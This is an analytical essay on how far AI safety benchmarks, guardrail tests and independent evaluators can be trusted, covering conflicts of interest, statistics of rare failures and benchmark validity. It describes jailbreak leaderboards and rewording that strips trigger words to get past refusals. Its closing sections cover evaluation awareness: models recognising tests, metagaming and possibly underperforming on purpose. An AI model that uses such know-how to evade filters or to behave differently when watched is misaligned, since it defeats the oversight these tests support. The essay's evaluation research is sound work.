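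iAfrica also reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Yet it developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models are on the tracker. The partnership clearly did not guarantee a good result, since an NVIDIA model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection. The more subtle risk is that a company that helps to design a benchmark knows what it contains, and may prepare for it without meaning to. Gray Swan also lists results for a version of an NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which is apparently partly its own work. For that entry, the tester and the developer would be the same company.

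Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations, including a version of Fortress, with one the company developed to test whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Developers can train on the public evaluations, so the company's own evaluation is more informative than the public ones if its items stay private.

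Alongside the index, Artificial Analysis published a list of risks that it drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organisations, several of which build language models. The index starts with the harms that most concerned its industry partners, such as child abuse and chemical weapons, so companies with a commercial interest in AI models influenced what it measures, even if they never saw a test item. It leaves out bias and manipulation for now, on the grounds that the right response there is a matter of judgement. Leaving them out makes the labels less open to dispute.

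NVIDIA was a partner in the guardrail comparison too, and its classifiers were among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. Readers can check much of the work by repeating it, because the comparison uses only public datasets and Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave each model. The choice of data is still a problem, because the Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard, one of the classifiers, and WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets. A third of WildGuard's average therefore comes from its own maker's test.

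FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards. Its staff collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on each of four models. They were looking for attacks that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

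They found such attacks for under $300 on the models from Google and xAI, but none on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of 1,000 random attempts succeeded, so the share of random combinations that would work on those two models is probably below 0.3%. This estimate doesn't cover techniques outside the toolkit. FAR.AI held back some attacks and stresses in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a model without a known jailbreak is "not certified secure".

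Two of FAR.AI's practices affect its independence. It gave each company the full findings before publication so that the company could correct errors and fix weaknesses. This is responsible, but once a company has fixed them, the same attacks can't independently test its next model. FAR.AI had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to repair the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), and the models that withstood its attacks were later ones from these two companies.

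That doesn't suggest favouritism, since FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models. The two companies may have better safeguards, or they may have learned more than their rivals about the kinds of attack FAR.AI uses. A second team with a different toolkit could help tell these explanations apart.

The trackers also have some ties to each other. NVIDIA is a partner of both Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, and Gray Swan and Scale AI both supported the Artificial Analysis list of risks. If two trackers rank the models in the same order, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the trackers had no ties.

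### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions external validity. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, companies should make sure that evaluation results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They should also have the model evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as their own staff. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. Otherwise, the company appoints the evaluator, so it still controls one of the choices that can compromise independence.

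The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations document how far a system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it, and that independent assessors, or internal experts who did not work directly on the system, assess it regularly. Judged by the four senses of independence, an internal expert would be a weak substitute for an outsider.

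In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no uniform rules govern these evaluators, who face possible conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess. A company that dislikes an evaluator's methods may be able to hire another one, and so in effect choose its own test.

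The White House has also discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of the most powerful models, and wants developers to submit these models 30 days before release. It doesn't plan to publish the details. Critics object that the methods for approving medicines and testing cars aren't secret. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that the science is too young for any certificate of safety, and that the government may have good reasons to keep what it learns about offensive cyber capabilities private. These reasons support withholding the test items and some of the findings, but they are a weaker case for withholding the whole method, because outsiders who don't know the method can't tell whether the government tests on anything the developers haven't already seen.

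## What a result on an independent dataset can show

A poor result on an independent dataset can refute a general claim of safety, but a good result supports the claim only for similar data. Suppose a company claims that its detector recognises jailbreaks from any source. If the detector catches only 40% of the attacks in a new, correctly labelled collection, the claim is false, however well the detector does elsewhere. If it catches 97%, the company has evidence that the detector works on the kinds of attack in that collection, but other kinds may still get through.

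Good results on several datasets are stronger evidence when the datasets differ. A detector that passes tests on forum jailbreaks, emails with hidden instructions and Korean chat logs has had three separate chances to fail. Passing on three collections of forum jailbreaks would show little more than passing on one. However, Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks with predetermined triggers, so a model could pass most of them and still have faults that none of them covers.

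### Zero failures

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least one failure would occur in n trials more than 95% of the time.

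| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A test of 300 trials can easily fail to show that a system's failure rate is below 1%, even when it is. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and a single failure raises the upper confidence limit to about 1.6%.

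Drug-safety researchers use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of 300 clean trials were in Polish, the limit on the failure rate in Polish is 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%.

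Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that a count of zero does not give a failure rate. They cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded anything in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be about 1 in 930. In their own example, they fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret codes without leaking information through its timing. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed in 2,000 runs, so it took a few hundred thousand runs to find out whether the fine-tuning had helped.

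Reichherzer and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer runs. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed under this method. The method also estimates how fast the failure rate changes with the strength of the reversal, and extrapolates from this to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the method needs token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning, which an outsider testing a closed model rarely has. It also estimates the failure rate only for the prompts in the test.

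Estimating a low failure rate takes even more trials than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth the size of the rate takes about 10 million runs. They tested language models on mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied, and found that failures were concentrated on a few inputs. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was set to 2/7.

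If safety failures are concentrated in the same way, a limit from the rule of three holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request and never on others. If such requests make up 1 in 100,000 test prompts, the model will probably pass 3,000 trials. In a product where they make up 1 in 50 prompts, the failure rate would be 2%. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same in use as in the test.

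### Why the dataset is the unit

The rule of three can be applied to the number of prompts when the claim is about more prompts from the same source, but for a claim about new sources, each dataset counts as one trial. Ten thousand prompts from one forum give a precise estimate of how a detector performs on that forum, but only one observation of how it performs on an unfamiliar source. If a detector passes tests on five datasets chosen at random from many possible sources, the 95% upper limit on the share of sources it would fail is 45%.

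Suppose a detector catches 95, 90, 85, 70 and 60% of the attacks in five datasets, each with 1,000 attacks. The calculation has four steps:

1. The mean is 80%.
2. The standard deviation is √((15² + 10² + 5² + 10² + 20²) / 4), or 14.6 points.
3. The 95% interval for the mean over all such sources is 80 ± 2.78 × 14.6 / √5, or about 62% to 98%.
4. The 95% interval for a sixth dataset is 80 ± 2.78 × 14.6 × √(1 + 1/5), which runs from about 36% to the ceiling of 100%.

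The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution and replaces the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only five numbers. If the evaluator instead pooled all 5,000 attacks and treated them as independent, the 95% interval would be 79% to 81%. That would be a reasonable forecast for new attacks from the same five sources in equal shares, but very misleading for a sixth source.

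Statisticians call the interval in the fourth step a prediction interval. It assumes that the six datasets are like random draws from one population of sources and that detection rates in that population follow a normal distribution. Neither assumption is quite true here, because evaluators pick datasets that are available and a normal distribution allows rates above 100%. The calculation also leaves out chance variation within each dataset, which is small with 1,000 attacks.

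The lower end of the interval depends heavily on the method. A standard formula from medical research uses a t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom, which moves the lower end from 36% to 29%. Converting the rates to log-odds first keeps the upper end below 100%, but the interval then runs from 19% to 99%.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test how well prediction intervals work. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true values only on average over many repetitions. When a meta-analysis includes few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the true values, but some cover much less, and a reader can't tell which kind they have. The standard formula's average coverage was also below 95% in these cases.

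Five datasets are also too few to estimate precisely how much sources differ. In the example, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 42 points. Adding datasets makes the average more certain but doesn't reduce the differences between sources. With 20 datasets and the same observed spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to 73–87%, while the interval for a new dataset would still start at about 49%.

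An operator may find a single probability easier to use. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* reporting the proportion of comparable new studies that would fall beyond a threshold that matters. For the five datasets, the same assumptions give a 28% chance that the detection rate on a sixth will be below 70%, and a 7% chance that it will be below 50%.

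Real guardrails' scores vary about as much across datasets as the invented detector's. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for LlamaGuard3-8B on seven sets of English prompts, ranging from 53.8 to 99.5 out of 100 with a mean of 79.4. The same calculation gives an interval from about 38 to the maximum of 100 for the score on an eighth dataset. F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in each dataset, so not all of this spread comes from the guardrail.

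Medical researchers already test prediction models on independent data. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that these models often do worse on new patients and recommends validating them on several outside samples. *Prediction of incident chronic kidney disease in community-based electronic health records*, a review of models that predict kidney disease, used a prediction interval to show how well a model might do in its next validation.

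### When harmful prompts are rare

Even if a detection rate transfers perfectly, most flags can be wrong when harmful prompts are rare. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones raises 10,094 flags per million prompts, and only 95 of them (0.94%) are correct.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take about 32,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Biswas set thresholds on 399 benign prompts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, that would only show that its false-positive rate is below about 0.75%.

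The detector may still be worth running. It flags 1% of the traffic and catches 95% of the harmful prompts, so a slower and more accurate model could check the flagged prompts. Its flags would be a poor basis for banning users automatically.

The share of harmful prompts also affects which system is best. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, tested ten language models and guardrails on balanced samples of about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. Hu then compared the six general-purpose models by the expected cost of their errors:

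cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo had the lower overall error rate when 5% of items were harmful (12% against 18%), and Qwen had the lower rate when 25% were (16% against 21%).

Hu's comparison omits the option of flagging nothing, which has a cost of π × λ. When 5% of inputs are harmful and both kinds of error have equal costs, that is 0.05, less than half of OLMo's cost. Flagging nothing also has a lower cost than OLMo in every other setting where Hu found OLMo to be the best choice, so an operator in one of those settings should question whether any of the six models is worth using.

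*Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* argues that medical researchers should use independent data from new populations to check what share of positive results are correct. Guardrail operators have the same reason to check this share in each new product.

### When a poor score is misleading

A poor result refutes a claim only if the claim covers the data and the labels are right. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnostic prescriptions. A classifier trained to flag every medical question would do badly on this company's data even though it correctly followed the policy it was trained on.

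OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows that a classifier's rules can still differ from the annotators' even when it can follow any written policy. Operators give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy along with the text to be labelled. OpenAI tested it on a moderation dataset it had released in 2022, using its internal policies, with one adapted to allow for later changes. For ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, it used a short prompt adapted from some of its policies. The larger model had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. Some of the errors may be the model's, but in others it may have applied OpenAI's wording correctly while the annotators followed a different rule.

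The model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test because that test gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the labels for all of them. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would match all ten only about 48% of the time if its errors were independent. The internal score therefore can't be compared with the two external ones.

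Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label measures more directly how much policy matters, because strict mode counts texts with this label as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe.

| Qwen3Guard-8B | F1, OpenAI's moderation dataset | F1, Aegis | Mean F1, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose mode | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Better mode for each dataset | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

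Switching modes raises the score on one of these two datasets and lowers it on the other, by 12 to 15 points. Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 and discloses that this uses the better mode for each dataset. An operator has to choose one mode for all traffic, and either mode alone would have averaged slightly below the 87.0 of an older guardrail, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

Wrong labels can also lower a score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight guardrail whose developers had 1,420 of its apparent failures on public benchmarks reviewed. They attributed 51.5% to wrong labels and 45.6% to real errors, and considered the rest controversial. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail, likewise argues that many of that guardrail's false positives are defensible.

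These reviews probably favour the developers. HaloGuard's review used its own written policy for each case, so some of the "wrong" labels may be correct under the benchmark's policy. The reviews also corrected labels only where the benchmark and the guardrail disagreed, so a harmful prompt that both wrongly treated as safe still counted as a success. The developers call their corrected scores a conservative lower bound, but correcting labels in this way can only raise a score. In a fairer review, outsiders would relabel a random sample of all items without seeing the guardrail's answers.

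A dataset may also cover uses the developers never intended. In Hu's tests, Google's ShieldGemma-9B missed 50.2% of harmful items, but its policy covers only four types of harm. This result is good evidence against using ShieldGemma as the only filter in a general chatbot, but weak evidence against Google's narrower claim about those four types, which a tester could check by keeping only the items that fall under them.

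### Do rankings transfer better than scores?

The better of two systems might stay better on new data even if their scores change, as happened with the models in the ImageNet replication. That would be enough for a buyer who only has to choose between products. Hu found that the ranking of five general-purpose models did not change when any one of the seven benchmarks was left out. But the models' average F1 scores ranged widely, from 0.44 to 0.82, and any two averages that each leave out a different benchmark still have five benchmarks in common. The stable ranking therefore doesn't show that one benchmark predicts the ranking on another.

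Qwen Team's results for older guardrails allow that comparison.

| Guardrail | F1, OpenAI's moderation dataset | F1, Aegis | F1, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 80.5 | 69.0 | 54.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 79.5 | 71.5 | 76.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 74.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 73.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
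| WildGuard-7B | 72.1 | 89.4 | 88.9 |

ShieldGemma-9B ranks first on OpenAI's dataset and last on WildGuardTest, and WildGuard-7B does the reverse. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.64 between these two datasets. It is 0.82 between Aegis and WildGuardTest, so the ranking transfers well between those two.

Differences in policy probably explain much of this pattern. Qwen3Guard's strict mode also does better on Aegis and WildGuardTest, and its loose mode does better on OpenAI's dataset. A guardrail may therefore rank first because it is about as strict as the annotators. Training data may matter too, since Hu notes that WildGuard's training data overlap with the benchmark of the same name.

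OpenAI's report contains a smaller reversal. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beat GPT-5 on the internal test and the 2022 dataset, but lost to it by 1.7 points on ToxicChat. Suleymanov and colleagues found a much larger reversal between two guardrails. LlamaGuard 3 caught 98% of 50 verified attacks and xGuard caught none, but on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, xGuard labelled 72% of items correctly and LlamaGuard 3 labelled 53%. xGuard's score of zero may indicate a faulty setup, as a zero may have in Majhi and colleagues' test of LlamaGuard.

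A ranking of systems is most likely to hold on another dataset when the two datasets have similar content and policies and the systems' scores are far apart. But a ranking can't show whether the best system is good enough. If two detectors catch 30% and 20% of a new kind of attack, their order may be the same as on the first dataset even though both are unfit for use.

### When to test on real traffic

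For a claim about one existing product, a random sample of its recent traffic is often better than an independent dataset. The sample has the right mix of languages, topics and harmless requests, and the operator can label it by the product's own policy. This sample is the best way to measure the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct.

Traffic is much less useful for measuring the detection rate when harm is rare. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers have to label about a million random prompts to find 100 harmful ones. Reviewing only flagged prompts takes less work, but it doesn't show what the detector missed. If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged prompts and find nothing harmful, the upper limit on the share of unflagged prompts that are harmful is 0.1%. That is ten times the share of harmful prompts in all the traffic, so even a detector that missed everything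 would probably pass this check. An independent dataset with hundreds of harmful prompts gives a usable detection rate, though only for the kinds of harm it contains.

A test can also resemble real traffic without being a sample of it. OpenAI designed its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations, to be more representative of real use than its older tests. When OpenAI used the larger gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, 99.1% of the model's responses to non-violent illicit requests were safe on the older test, but 67.4% were safe on the newer one. OpenAI deliberately made the newer test harder, so 67.4% is not an estimate of how often the model would respond safely in a product. OpenAI also advises against using this model as a chatbot.

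A product has no traffic to sample before launch, and afterward its traffic contains only what current users and attackers send. A company that plans to open an English-language service to Polish customers, or to let its chatbot read incoming email, can learn little about the new risks from last month's conversations. It needs Polish prompts, or emails with hidden instructions, from a source other than its own traffic.

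## What an independent dataset cannot show about deployed behaviour

A company that gets Polish prompts or emails containing hidden attacks from an outside source can still learn little about its product if the test measures the wrong property. A test of the right property can also mislead if the system behaves differently in use, as some language models may because they can recognise when they are being tested.

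### Single turns and fixed prompts

Yu and colleagues recorded how each of 210 safety benchmarks defines a risk, scores it and connects the score to the real world. They found that 79% mostly reduce safety to pass or fail, and that 143 (68%) use isolated single turns, in which the model reads one message and gives one answer. Such a test can't detect a model that refuses a request at first and gives in after ten more messages. It may suit a product that answers one question at a time, but not a companion chatbot or an agent that works for hours.

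Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. When a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, usually nobody has checked whether users experience half as much harm. Yu and colleagues attribute this to developers substituting a set of prompts for "safety", then a number for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Each step can lose part of the meaning. They advise readers to treat their benchmark counts as rough, since people coded the benchmarks by hand.

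### Do benchmarks of the same property agree?

If two benchmarks both measure refusal of harmful requests, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems, then calculated the rank correlation for every remaining pair.

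Capability benchmarks in the same group correlated consistently with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model's rank on one refusal benchmark may therefore be of almost no use for predicting its rank on another.

These benchmarks can agree weakly without any of them being bad, because "bias" can mean prejudice in a hiring decision or an offensive joke, and a model may avoid one but not the other. Desai and colleagues therefore treat low correlations as a reason to look more closely. But even if the benchmarks are sound, someone choosing a model will find their names a poor guide to what their scores predict.

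Strong agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because it may come from how they are scored. Desai and colleagues compared two possible reasons for a correlation, a shared property and a shared format (multiple choice, free text checked against a fixed answer, or free text graded by a language model). Format had about twice the effect, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526, and sharing a property no longer made two benchmarks more alike. Similarly, among bias benchmarks, rankings for racial bias and gender bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for racial bias on two different benchmarks.

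BBQ's accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that developers report for a new commercial model. In the same study, models' ranks on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it misread the text.

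In another benchmark, models use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they lose points for giving different answers for different groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may therefore score lower. As with TruthfulQA, new questions of the same design would have the same problem.

### One score for several behaviours

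A benchmark can also combine largely unrelated behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a suite created by Kaiyom and colleagues. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so these datasets hardly distinguish between current models. Such saturation is also common outside safety. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

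The remaining dataset is HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed it with item response theory, a method psychologists use for exams. In its simplest form, the method assigns each language model one ability level and each item a difficulty, then uses them to calculate the probability that the model passes the item. If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, one ability level per model should be enough to predict the results.

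The researchers had results for 81 models on 398 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and predicted the hidden part, repeating this five times. The best version with one level per model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A version with three levels, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, reached about 77% and predicted better all five times.

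Copyright seems to cause most of the trouble. The levels for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests raised the average probability only from about 75% to 76%, though it rose in all five repeats. Reporting copyright separately might therefore fix much of the problem.

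An invented example shows what the single score can conceal.

| Items passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (100 items) | 20 | 95 |
| All other harmful requests (298 items) | 250 | 175 |
| Total (398 items) | 270 | 270 |

Both models score 68%, but A complies with 48 of the other harmful requests and B with 123. A hospital or school would probably prefer A, and a publisher might prefer B.

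The mix of items can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and still found 13 items on which the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models within each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. They caution that this matching can also hide real differences. The groups were small, with 21 and 11 models. The results apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it, with two language models as graders.

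### Obvious trigger words

Much of the evidence in research on harmful prompts comes from AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the wording of both datasets in *Intent Laundering*. They work for Labelbox, which sells data for AI development and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of free datasets.

Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two datasets and found many expressions such as "steal", "hack" and "without getting caught", which they call triggering cues. People with harmful aims usually have reason to hide them, but many of these prompts make them explicit. A model can learn to refuse such prompts by reacting to a few words, just as Wang and colleagues' probes flagged harmless requests that contained alarming vocabulary.

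Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates, so a perfect score reflects far fewer than 520 separate trials. At a strict similarity threshold, over 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with 84% in HarmBench and nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

When Golchin and Wetter removed the triggering cues but tried to keep the aim of each request, ten models went from mostly refusing to mostly complying. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. These figures are less certain than the counts of duplicates, because a language model judged the answers and rewording a request can change how much harm an answer would do. Still, they fit Young's finding that guardrails missed far more harmful prompts when the wording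 was less explicit.

The two datasets are still useful, because some people do type harmful requests openly, and a model that fails even on those has a serious problem. But passing doesn't show that the model will safely handle harmful requests that sound innocent.

### Why several datasets can share a flaw

Using several datasets from different authors may not avoid these problems, because many safety datasets reuse older ones, as Röttger and colleagues found. Golchin and Wetter describe StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, and count more than 5,700 papers that cite at least one of the six. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guardrails, uses one test set taken from AdvBench and another, MaliciousInstruct, that it describes as similar to AdvBench. A guardrail that reacts to words such as "steal" could do well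 on both.

This shared origin also makes the tests in Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers less independent of each other. Their held-out jailbreak benchmark, StrongREJECT, belongs to the same family as the benchmarks that guided the search, so the Petri audit was the more independent check.

If an independent dataset shares a flaw with the original, passing it can provide no new evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a detector is equally likely to recognise harmful intent or only trigger words. A detector that recognises intent passes any dataset with a probability of 90%. One that recognises only trigger words passes with a probability of 90% if the dataset is full of them and 30% if it is not. A pass therefore leaves the evaluator's probability that the detector recognises intent at 50% if the dataset is full of trigger words, but raises it to 75% if it is not.

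- If the detector passes three datasets without trigger words, the probability that it recognises intent rises from 50% to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³), or 96%.
- If it passes three datasets full of trigger words, the probability stays at 50%, because both kinds of detector were equally likely to pass.

Datasets can share a flaw even if they have no prompts in common. Ten teams might each write their own prompts but all test only single-turn conversations, or all use the same language model to grade the answers. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that benchmarks graded by the same model would tend to agree whatever they were supposed to measure.

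A second dataset is more useful if a suspected shortcut would fail on it. XSTest, for example, would expose a detector that relies on alarming words. An evaluator who suspects that an automated grader's habits are skewing the scores can have people grade a sample of the same answers.

### What changes after release

A benchmark tests a model under fixed conditions, but the operator of a product keeps changing the conditions in which the model is used. The operator may connect the model to email or a payment system that no test included. Tasks may also get longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1% in a one-step test and about 63% in a hundred-step job.

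Users change too, and people trying to get around a defence adapt to it, so a detection rate measured before release may not last. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, one of whom mentioned bad advice about the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy as a kind of harmful content that had only recently become common. An older test of medical misinformation would not cover it. Only one of the five regularly updated their benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost, and one said he had lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark.

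The harm from a given failure rate also depends on how many people use the product. Yu and colleagues estimated this for American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below the standard for good care 12.5% of the time. But the estimated number of such interactions a month was about 46,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The monthly estimates rest on several assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help, and are only illustrative.

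### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users. It might also behave worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or it might deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

Keeping a dataset secret stops developers from training on its prompts, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar prompt as a test from its style, and the subject alone may be enough. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it covers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give current models. A model with this information could reasonably identify such a task as a possible test, however realistic the details are.

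The institute measures awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested without any prompting, and by asking models directly whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the direct method on 12 models, with 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest one did best.

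These scores may partly reflect where the conversations came from. In one of the study's experiments, every model rated real conversations with Claude as more lifelike than those with other companies' models. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the answers, and would have explained none if the models had judged only whether the conversation was a test. Fomin's classifier, which could identify a prompt's dataset, used the same sort of clue. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues corrected for part of this effect.

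A much larger difference appears in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in ordinary tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. The study also measured "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how its overseers will check or score its work.

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Tests | Real conversations |
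|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conversation as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Some of the tests were private, but that had not made them hard to recognise. The model's reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

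To see how misleading a test could be, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.05% of tests and 4.75% of real conversations. This is an extreme case, since a model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted.

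### Awareness during training

Models sometimes raise the question of whether they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of a model's responses with reasoning about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe metagaming in OpenAI's o3 as a product of training aimed purely at capabilities, so it can evidently develop without anyone rewarding good behaviour on safety tests. They also report that, according to Anthropic, mentions of testing by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which company has the bigger problem.

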